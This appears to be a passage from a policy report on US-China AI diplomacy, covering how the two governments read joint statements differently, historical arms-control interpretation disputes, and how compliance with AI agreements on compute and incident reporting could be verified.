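The signatories might settle the question through the common framework for evaluating models that they promised, though they set no deadline for it. They also recognised that the international network of AI safety institutes could help to make results comparable. A firmer clause in the text calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" of compliance with official safety standards. A national authority could therefore remove much of the discretion by adopting a standard that specifies when outsiders must test a model. Until then, governments could ask developers either to allow outside testing of every major new model or to publish their reasons for refusing.

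Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding does not define "major" military action. In peacetime the vagueness may cause no trouble, because neither government can easily see how the other makes military decisions. The definition would matter most in a crisis, when the two governments would have the least time to discuss it. A commander might have minutes to decide whether an automated strike on a single ship counts as major, and the other side would judge that decision by its own definition.

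The new AI dialogue could provide a forum for defining an operation, but trade negotiators lead it and would need help from military officers. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent said in November the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne, so they could soon tell their officials to work on the definition.

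A short list would probably work better than a general definition. The two governments could agree that a person must approve any attack on the other's territory, ships, aircraft or satellites, whatever its size. They would not need to settle what "major" means elsewhere. But a list also shows which automated attacks the agreement permits, and either military may prefer to keep its rival uncertain.

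## How governments come to read the same words differently

Even if Trump and Xi agreed on a list of attacks that a person must approve, their governments might disagree about what it means a few years later. Both sides choose constructive ambiguity, but readings also diverge without anyone planning it. For example, a translator may pick a word with a wider meaning, or a new president may inherit a sentence without knowing why the negotiators chose it.

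### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and unintended behavior, while AI security usually means protecting systems or countries from attackers. A Chinese official who promises to cooperate on AI *anquan* may be thinking of runaway models, hackers, leaked data or online content that threatens political order. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers saw a change of priorities, but the usual Chinese translation of the name stayed the same.

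Chinese speakers can distinguish safety from security when they need to. Nuclear specialists use *anquan* for the safety of a reactor and *anbao* for guarding it against theft and sabotage. But this usage is not consistent, and Chinese officials called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 *anquan* summits. AI negotiators would do better to name the danger they mean than to argue over which word to use.

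The September incident channel has a similar problem. In Xinhua's Chinese-language list of the summit's outcomes, the word for "incident" is *shijian*, which covers almost any notable event, including a deliberate attack. *Shigu*, the word for an accident, would have been narrower. American officials might expect a call about an escaped agent while Chinese officials expect one about hacking.

In the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations with China, the United States "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan, but the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which commonly means "recognise". The Chinese text of the earlier Shanghai Communiqué had used a weaker phrase, closer to "is aware". American officials told the Senate that only the English word counted for the United States. The 1979 communiqué had no rule for resolving differences between the two texts, so each government could keep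 citing its own version.

Governments can also attach different definitions to a term that translates perfectly well. In April 2018 China announced at the UN weapons talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its position paper listed five features of such a weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
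- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Few generals would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but accepts an order to return would fall outside the definition. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have essentially these five features and should be banned, and "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control and need only regulation. This later position covers more weapons but would not ban any more of them. Austria and China therefore mean very different sets of weapons when they both say they favour a ban.

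### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

In nuclear theory, "strategic stability" traditionally describes two nuclear powers that have no incentive to strike first, because each knows the other could still retaliate (Rust, 2026, *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*). At their May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability, and both governments published the phrase.

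In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang explained what China meant by it. He described four kinds of stability, in which cooperation is "the mainstay", competition stays within limits, differences are manageable and war is unacceptable. He added that both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's core interests and "right to development". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) puts the relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" and does not appear to define it further.

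Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that Washington publicized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) finds further gaps between the accounts on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | White House account, May 2026 | Chinese account, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The "most important issue" between the two countries |
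| Iran | It "cannot have a nuclear weapon" | Dialogue and a lasting ceasefire |
| North Korea | A shared goal of denuclearisation | Not affirmed |
| Trade boards | The "cornerstone" of the agreement | One result among several, with details still under discussion |
| AI dialogue | No announcement at first | Announced on 19 May |

Each government published what it wanted and left out what it found awkward, but an omission does not prove that the leaders disagreed. Four months later, China's list of outcomes recorded the presidents' agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. China may have accepted the point in May and preferred not to announce it. Its silence about the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is likewise weak evidence of disagreement.

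The phrase "constructive strategic stability" also carries more weight in Beijing than in Washington. Clarke (2026) explains that Chinese leaders use official formulations, called *tifa*, to define and build their political agendas, and that changes in them have long signalled changes of policy. The phrase is now the formulation for relations with the United States, so Chinese officials are expected to work from it, even though their American counterparts can treat it as a line in a fact sheet.

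Rust is more hopeful. He notes that Xi, by accepting managed competition, dropped China's long-standing objection to describing the relationship as competitive. He also cites Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who says this was the first time the United States had accepted a concept China proposed for the relationship. Both points are fair, but they concern the tone of the relationship more than either government's obligations. An American arms sale to Taiwan would still violate strategic stability as Wang defined it, but nothing the White House wrote.

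The action plan on strategic stability that the presidents agreed to draw up in Shenzhen could create the same difficulty for AI. An American nuclear specialist would probably want the plan to cover warning systems and human control of weapons. A Chinese diplomat could argue that the "right to development" rules out export controls on AI chips. Each would be using "strategic stability" as their own government understands it.

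In September the wording moved slightly towards China's definition. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) added "respect" before "fairness, and reciprocity". *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wang Yi as saying that the two sides had "further enriched" the meaning of the phrase. The title of the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes only fairness and reciprocity.

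### "Super intelligence" and audiences at home

A leader may choose a word for voters that diplomats then have to work with. On 22 September 2026, Trump announced that official American documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Xi arrived in Washington the next day, and by the end of his visit the White House had announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term.

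The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which labels the new dialogue and incident channel "SI". China's official English text labels both "AI", and the Chinese-language version uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' versions together, and they also differ slightly on when the next exchange was due. The American version has "by November" and the Chinese version "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

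When reporters asked about the American term on 26 September, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that China respected the American choice and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This implies that they had not yet reached one. In the Chinese original, which the state broadcaster CCTV published, the spokesperson said China respected the American *tifa*, the word that Clarke explains. China seems to have accepted that Washington has its own official formulation, while keeping a different one. Xi may simply not have objected when Trump used the term, and the White House may have counted that as agreement.

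The term "super intelligence" is unsettled even in Washington. On 29 September, Trump signed an order giving his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In early December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still used "AI" and noted that developers usually use the new term for something still hypothetical.

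Under that technical meaning, an "SI incident" would require a system that no company is known to have built, so the channel would never be used. No official seems to intend this, so the immediate harm is small. The ambiguity would cause more trouble in a negotiation about dangerous systems, because a treaty prohibiting "superintelligence" would ban a future technology as researchers use the word, but every chatbot as the president uses it. American negotiators would have to define the word or invent another.

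The two governments also describe the purpose of the dialogue differently at home. In May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry wanted the countries to work together to "improve the governance of AI". After the September summit, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing could therefore see a Chinese proposal for common rules as the natural next step, while Washington could see it as a breach of the terms. The 2024 talks had a milder version of this problem. In Geopolitechs's view, China saw them partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks.

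### The heavy missile

A readout is a one-sided statement, and arms control provides a clear test of how much such statements achieve. In the SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They also promised not to convert launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted to define "heavy", because a bigger missile could carry more warheads. The Soviet Union, which was developing new missiles, refused.

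In a formal statement of its own, the American delegation then regretted the lack of a common definition. It said the United States would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. Within a few years the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which was roughly 50% larger and carried a far heavier payload.

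Critics in Washington accused the Soviet Union of cheating. But the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile, and American officials eventually conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The SALT II treaty of 1979 adopted the Soviet reading, defining a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest existing light missile, which by then was the SS-19.

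The American statement was somewhat useful at home because it let the Nixon administration tell Congress that it had dealt with the problem. It was also dangerous because it made the agreement look stronger than it was. Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness, but the Soviet refusal in 1972 was on the record, while nobody outside the room knows what Xi said.

### A new government

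Officials who inherit a promise may not know or care what their predecessors meant by it. According to Davenport's summary, President Reagan assured Taiwan's leaders in 1982 that Washington would not discuss arms sales to Taiwan with Beijing. In the narrower American wording, the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing on such sales. Flying home from the May summit, Trump told reporters that he had discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi, and asked whether he should have refused because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982".

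An American envoy had passed on the message, and there was no signed agreement. Read literally, the message described what Washington had conceded by 1982 and did not mention later presidents, but for more than forty years Taiwan had understood it as a standing policy. The day before Trump's remarks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had insisted that American policy on Taiwan was unchanged.

AI diplomacy has already lost some continuity in this way. According to Asia Society, neither the channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 nor the State Department position behind it survived the change of American government. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons remains, but a later administration could keep it and drop the 2022 policy that explained what Washington meant by human control. It would not have to announce that its reading had changed.

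### A technology the drafters did not expect

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was binding and detailed, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, but its parties later disagreed about what it meant. Article V prohibited each side from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included research on space-based lasers to shoot down missiles. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons.

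The argument for this broad reading began with Article II, which described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, took this to mean that the ban in Article V covered only those kinds of equipment. On this reading, lasers came under a separate text, Agreed Statement D, which dealt with systems based on "other physical principles". That statement required the parties to discuss limits on such systems before deployment but did not mention testing.

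Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the word "currently" meant the list only gave examples, so Article V covered any device that did the same job. They said Statement D added a restriction on lasers at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed some defences, and did not permit lasers in space. The Nixon administration had described the treaty to the Senate in this way, and both governments had behaved accordingly for thirteen years. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, and the Soviet government both rejected the new reading.

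The narrow reading seems clearly better, since a ban on space-based defences that exempted every new kind would have been nearly pointless. The treaty's legal form gave some people standing to argue for that reading. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the ratification record and the secret negotiating record and published his objections in 1987. Congress then used the defence budget to keep tests within the narrow reading. The administration had already said it would follow that reading as a matter of policy, while insisting that it had the right to go further. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

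A treaty with a compute threshold could soon run into the same problem. Suppose it limits the operations used to train a model. Developers then find that they can get a more capable system if an existing model first generates practice problems and solutions, which takes a great deal of computation, and the new model trains briefly on the results. One government counts the operations that produced the data, and the other counts only the final training. The drafters never had to decide which operations count, because the method was unimportant when they wrote the text.

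### What Gorbachev heard

On 9 February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow to discuss whether a reunified Germany could belong to NATO. Baker raised the possibility of an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. Gorbachev replied that any extension of NATO's zone was unacceptable, and Baker agreed. West German chancellor Helmut Kohl spoke in similar terms the next day.

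Neither side put a general promise about NATO expansion into writing. The treaty that settled Germany's status in September 1990 barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but did not mention any country further east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Russian leaders have accused the West of breaking its word ever since.

Governments have since released American, German and Soviet records of the meetings, which match fairly well. The dispute is over what the words covered and whether they still counted after the negotiations ended.

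The historian Mark Kramer argues that the conversations concerned only East Germany. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, still existed, and hardly anyone was discussing Polish membership of NATO. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson answers that American officials repeatedly gave the Soviet Union reason to expect that NATO would stay where it was, and that diplomats routinely rely on such informal assurances. Gorbachev supported parts of both views in 2014, when he said that nobody had discussed NATO's expansion in 1990 but that the later expansion violated the spirit of what the West had told him.

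A lawyer for Moscow could cite the Ihlen case, in which a foreign minister's oral answer bound Norway. But Ihlen gave a final answer to a definite request, whereas Baker was floating an idea early in a negotiation that ended in a signed treaty on the same subject. A court would probably have looked to the treaty. That legal answer has done little to settle the political dispute, because Russians who feel deceived are not alleging a breach of contract.

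| | Heavy missiles | Missile defence | NATO's expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the disputed point | One-sided written statement | Binding treaty | Oral assurance |
| When the readings parted | At signature | After 13 years | Within a few years |
| Who could contest the new reading | Critics at home, with no agreed text to cite | Senators, the original negotiators and Moscow | Moscow, with no text and no forum |
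| Result | The Soviet reading prevailed | American tests stayed within the original reading | Still disputed |

The binding text did best of the three. It made a self-serving interpretation harder to act on, though it did not stop a government from adopting one. This was partly because the opposition party controlled the US Senate from 1987 and many of the proposed weapons were years from a serious test. China has no legislature that would publicly dispute the leadership's reading of an AI treaty, so an American government could not count on the same protection against a self-serving Chinese interpretation.

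### Keeping the readings together

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has rules for such disputes. Under Article 31, the parties read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also take account of later agreements about its meaning and of practice that shows such an agreement. A statement by one party counts as context only if the others accepted it as related to the treaty, and the American definition of a heavy missile would have failed that test. Article 32 lets the parties use the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

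Under Article 33, if a treaty has two authentic texts, both have equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails, and the terms should mean the same thing in each. If the ordinary methods of interpretation don't resolve a difference, the parties adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to its own Statute in 2001. The English text refers to interim measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French *doivent être prises* sounds like an order. The Court decided that the measures were binding, because otherwise a state could destroy the rights at stake before the judges ruled.

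If an AI treaty used "safety" in its English text and *anquan* in its Chinese text, the same method would require a meaning that fitted both texts and the treaty's purpose. These three articles apply as law only to treaties. Governments could promise to interpret a joint statement in the same way, but they would seldom have a judge to hold them to it.

Two governments can record a shared interpretation in an agreed statement, without a treaty. This is probably the most useful remedy, but it requires exact drafting. SALT I came with an agreed statement that neither side would significantly enlarge its missile silos, and a further understanding that "significantly" meant by more than 10 to 15 percent of their existing dimensions. This left unclear whether a silo could be made both wider and deeper. Widening a silo by 15 percent adds about 32 percent to its volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), while also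 making it 15 percent deeper brings the increase to about 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II removed the doubt by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent, whichever dimensions changed.

**Two official languages.** Governments issuing a joint statement can also adopt English and Chinese versions together after interpreters have compared them line by line. They should add a sentence on which version prevails, or on how to resolve a difference, since Article 33 will not supply one. Under many of China's investment treaties, the English text prevails if the versions differ. This remedy doesn't work for an unwritten understanding, and issuing separate readouts in two languages only adds more versions.

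The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty assigned questions of interpretation to a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately, normally twice a year. A commission can agree on a reading while the issue is still technical, before either leader has taken a public position. The US-Chinese AI dialogue could do this without a treaty if the same experts kept attending, but it would be easier to cancel than a treaty commission. Davenport recalls that China broke off talks on nuclear risks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

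**Bilingual glossaries** need no treaty either, and they have good precedents. American and Chinese scientists published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty issued a glossary of more than 200 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China led the work. A glossary can show that two governments define a word differently, but it cannot make either of them change its policy, and no glossary would make China drop the five features it uses to define an autonomous weapon.

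Washington and Beijing do not appear to share an official glossary of AI terms. Experts in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have worked on common definitions, but neither government has to use them. The officials who run the incident channel could begin with a few entries, such as "incident", "loss of control" and the two English meanings of *anquan*, and add examples of events that each side would and would not report.

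## How compliance could be checked under each form

Even with a shared glossary, the US and Chinese governments would each want to know whether the other was reporting its AI incidents. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some parts of it depend on a shared text, while a government can do others alone.

### Six steps

The governments have to define what they are counting and declare a baseline, such as a list of large data centres. Each side then needs access to evidence about the other so that it can look for possible breaches, judge whether they are breaches, and respond. The table applies these steps to a limit on AI training.

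| Step | What it involves | Can one government do it alone? | Does it need a shared text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Which chips and operations count | Only for its own purposes | Yes, in practice |
| Declare | Lists of data centres, chips and large training runs | It can estimate the other side's figures | Yes, if the lists are to be comparable |
| Gain access | Satellite images, spying or visits by inspectors | Yes, except for visits | For regular visits |
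| Detect | Comparing the evidence with the limit and the lists | Yes | No, but a declared figure helps |
| Judge | Deciding whether an oddity is a violation | Yes, though the other side may reject the verdict | For a joint commission or neutral body |
| Respond | Complaints, sanctions or resumed training | Yes | No |

Checking compliance with an unwritten understanding depends almost entirely on national technical means, the tools, such as satellites, that a state uses to watch another without its cooperation. Even these tools work better under a written agreement. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Without such a promise, a government that disguised a data centre as a warehouse would not be breaking any rule.

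A written agreement can provide for inspections without being a treaty. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment, yet it included intrusive inspections. Nor does a treaty guarantee them, since the Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectors. Legal force matters most when the evidence belongs to a private company. The US government would need a statute to send foreign inspectors into an unwilling company's building, just as it would to compel incident reports. It would probably need warrants for the inspections too. A treaty could oblige the government to obtain those powers, but a joint statement could only encourage it to.

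### How much detection is enough

The risk of getting caught can deter a government from cheating even if detection isn't certain. Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating and loses 25 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 10 − 25*p*, so *p* must exceed 40 percent to deter it. If cheating gained it 20, *p* would have to exceed 80 percent, and if cheating gained it 30, even certain detection would not be enough.

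The calculation assumes that a cheater keeps the gain after being caught. If discovery comes early enough to cancel the gain, for example because the government has to stop a training run halfway, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 25*p*, and a detection rate of about 29 percent is enough to deter it. With a gain of 30, the required rate rises to about 55 percent. In a race to superintelligence, where the gain could be enormous, detecting a violation early may matter more than detecting it reliably.

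A potential cheater is deterred by how likely it thinks it is to be caught. An intelligence agency that hides its best methods therefore deters less cheating than it could, but if it reveals them, cheaters can learn to avoid them.

### Seeing enough without revealing too much

Inspectors could in principle raise the chance of detection almost to certainty, yet governments rarely let them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why with a model of two states. One can arm in secret, and the other watches and can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Ignoring a small discount on the next round, a deal without inspections can work if

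[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal, which the cheater would lose if caught. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. A state has to watch its rival more closely the faster the rival can arm and the more it would gain.

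The first λ comes from the model's assumption that everyone learns of a success at once. That is reasonable for a state that wants to bargain with its new weapon, but a government with a powerful hacking AI might benefit most from keeping it secret. The expected loss would then be smaller, so an AI agreement would need better monitoring than the model implies.

If outside observation is too weak, the watched state can admit inspectors, which raises τ. But the inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a conflict. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states will not make a deal.

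Iraq in the 1990s shows how inspections can fail when they also threaten the inspected government's security. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of such sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

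In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. That is encouraging for AI, because engineers can try to build inspection tools that reveal less. But the model leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. A neutral inspectorate could also reduce the risk of revealing more than compliance, provided both sides believed that neither had planted spies in it, as the CIA had in the inspection teams in Iraq.

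### Civilian and military uses that look alike

How much inspectors need to see, and how much an inspection would reveal, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
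| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: good prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements with few or no inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

"Dual Use Deception" uses the term "dead zone" for technologies that a state would have to inspect closely to detect cheating, but where such an inspection would reveal far too much about the other side. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. American officials insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

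Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, since whatever makes a system military is hidden in its code. This is convincing for software that picks targets, but less so for training the largest models, which takes buildings full of specialised chips. Outsiders can often locate a data centre, like a nuclear plant, but cannot judge it without going inside. Unlike a nuclear plant, a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army at the same time, so an inspection could expose all of them.

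### Finding data centres and chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it. The paper measures size in Nvidia H100 chips, about 10,000 of which draw 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks oddly large beside such a small building. An image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This result comes from only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

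The last two columns below show how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a training run, assuming each chip achieves 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second.

| H100s | What an observer could see | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Distinctive cooling towers or chiller plants | 3 days | 9.5 months |
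| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A limit of 10^24 operations, as in the superintelligence draft, would therefore be very hard to enforce by satellite, because a cluster that looks like a hotel from the air could exceed it within a month. Satellites are much better suited to a limit of 10^26, although Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a determined government might hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

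Electricity records have a similar weakness. Bitcoin mines and chemical plants draw steady power day and night, as AI data centers do, and the other government's utilities would have to hand over the records.

Governments could count chips without having to recognise the buildings that hold them. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and their high-speed memory comes from three companies, so governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the 20.2 million chips in one worldwide count, researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, which is far more than an illegal training run would need.

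Inspectors also could not focus only on a few well-known companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.

### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared training runs happened as described, that those runs followed the rules, that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in declared data centres but only 15 percent in hidden ones, the effective detection rate is about 15 percent.

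They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle handle all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Commercial versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared run | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
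| Sensors and reruns | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat part of it | Needs new sensors, tests and secure computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted communications | In use now, reliability unclear |

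Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and visits to suspect sites only as supplements, because a cheater could hide a data centre underground or spread a training run over many small sites.

Checking a training record would work roughly like an audit. The developer declares its code and data and saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether they get the same result. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals and inspectors repeated 20, they would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of picking at least one false interval. They would also compare the declared work with power measurements to see whether the chips had done anything else.

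To protect trade secrets, the reruns could take place on a computer that both governments helped secure and that reported only whether the developer passed. This is an attempt to reduce Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a small version with Anthropic, using chips designed to keep both the model and the tests confidential. Nobody has yet shown that such a system could withstand a government determined to break it.

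Measurement error could also hide violations. If sensors could not account for 2 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, its owner could secretly use 2,000 of them and reach a limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. The same error would matter much less under a limit of 10^26, which those chips would need four years to reach.

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. A government could still pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Automation also makes secrecy easier, because a laboratory whose AI systems do most of the research needs fewer people who know its purpose.

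Some companies already let outsiders see confidential evidence. The evaluation group METR had non-public material and answers to more than two dozen questions when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed independent evaluators with access similar to its own risk teams'. Governments could learn from these arrangements what an inspector needs to ask for. But the company chooses to cooperate and picks outsiders it trusts, which is much easier than admitting officials from a rival power.

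### Why compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds go out of date for reasons besides better algorithms. Better chips fit the same number of operations in a smaller building, and newer methods can spread training across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure also covers the later stages of training, and called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's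 strongest models may have used more.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The two at 10^27 would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models with at least a factor of ten to spare. A lower limit is stricter on paper but harder to check. A run of 10^26 operations takes 10,000 H100s about nine and a half months, and a site of that size is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold each year, about 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time after a little over two years.

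Compute can still be a useful measure. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on all the chips a laboratory uses might therefore stay effective longer than a cap on any single run. Governments could also restrict research on better algorithms, as the superintelligence draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions, but warns that such work could also guide evaders.

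OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could respect the limit and still build a much more capable system. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss.

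Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could cover the newest and largest systems, and that a threshold would give governments a few years to prepare defences against what smaller developers will be able to build later.

### Promises about use

The understandings reached at Lima and Shenzhen limit how governments use AI, which leaves much less to observe from outside. To find out whether a person made a decision, an inspector would have to examine the command system, including how warnings reach the leader and how orders go out. An enemy planning a first strike would want the same information, so the access needed to catch cheating would almost certainly be too dangerous to grant.

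The two militaries could demonstrate their procedures to each other or release records after an accident, but a demonstration shows only that a human can take part, and a military can edit its records before releasing them. Putting the Lima sentence into a treaty would not solve either problem. It might lead each military to write the rule into its own orders, which would give officers grounds to object to a system that broke it, but the other government would seldom hear of their objections.

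Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should manage behaviour instead of capabilities. This works for behaviour with visible effects. If two governments promised not to use AI to attack hospitals' computers, the victims would notice a breach, though investigators might struggle to prove who was behind it. The approach doesn't work for a promise about how a decision is made, and it lets a government respond only after the damage is done.

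Incident reporting falls in between. Suppose American intelligence independently learns of ten serious AI incidents in China, and China reports six of them. Washington could guess that China reports about 60 percent of its incidents. The true share is probably lower, because a government has least reason to hide the incidents that spies and journalists find. This rough test needs no inspectors and would work for the September incident channel if the two sides had agreed on what counts as an incident.

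### Combining several checks

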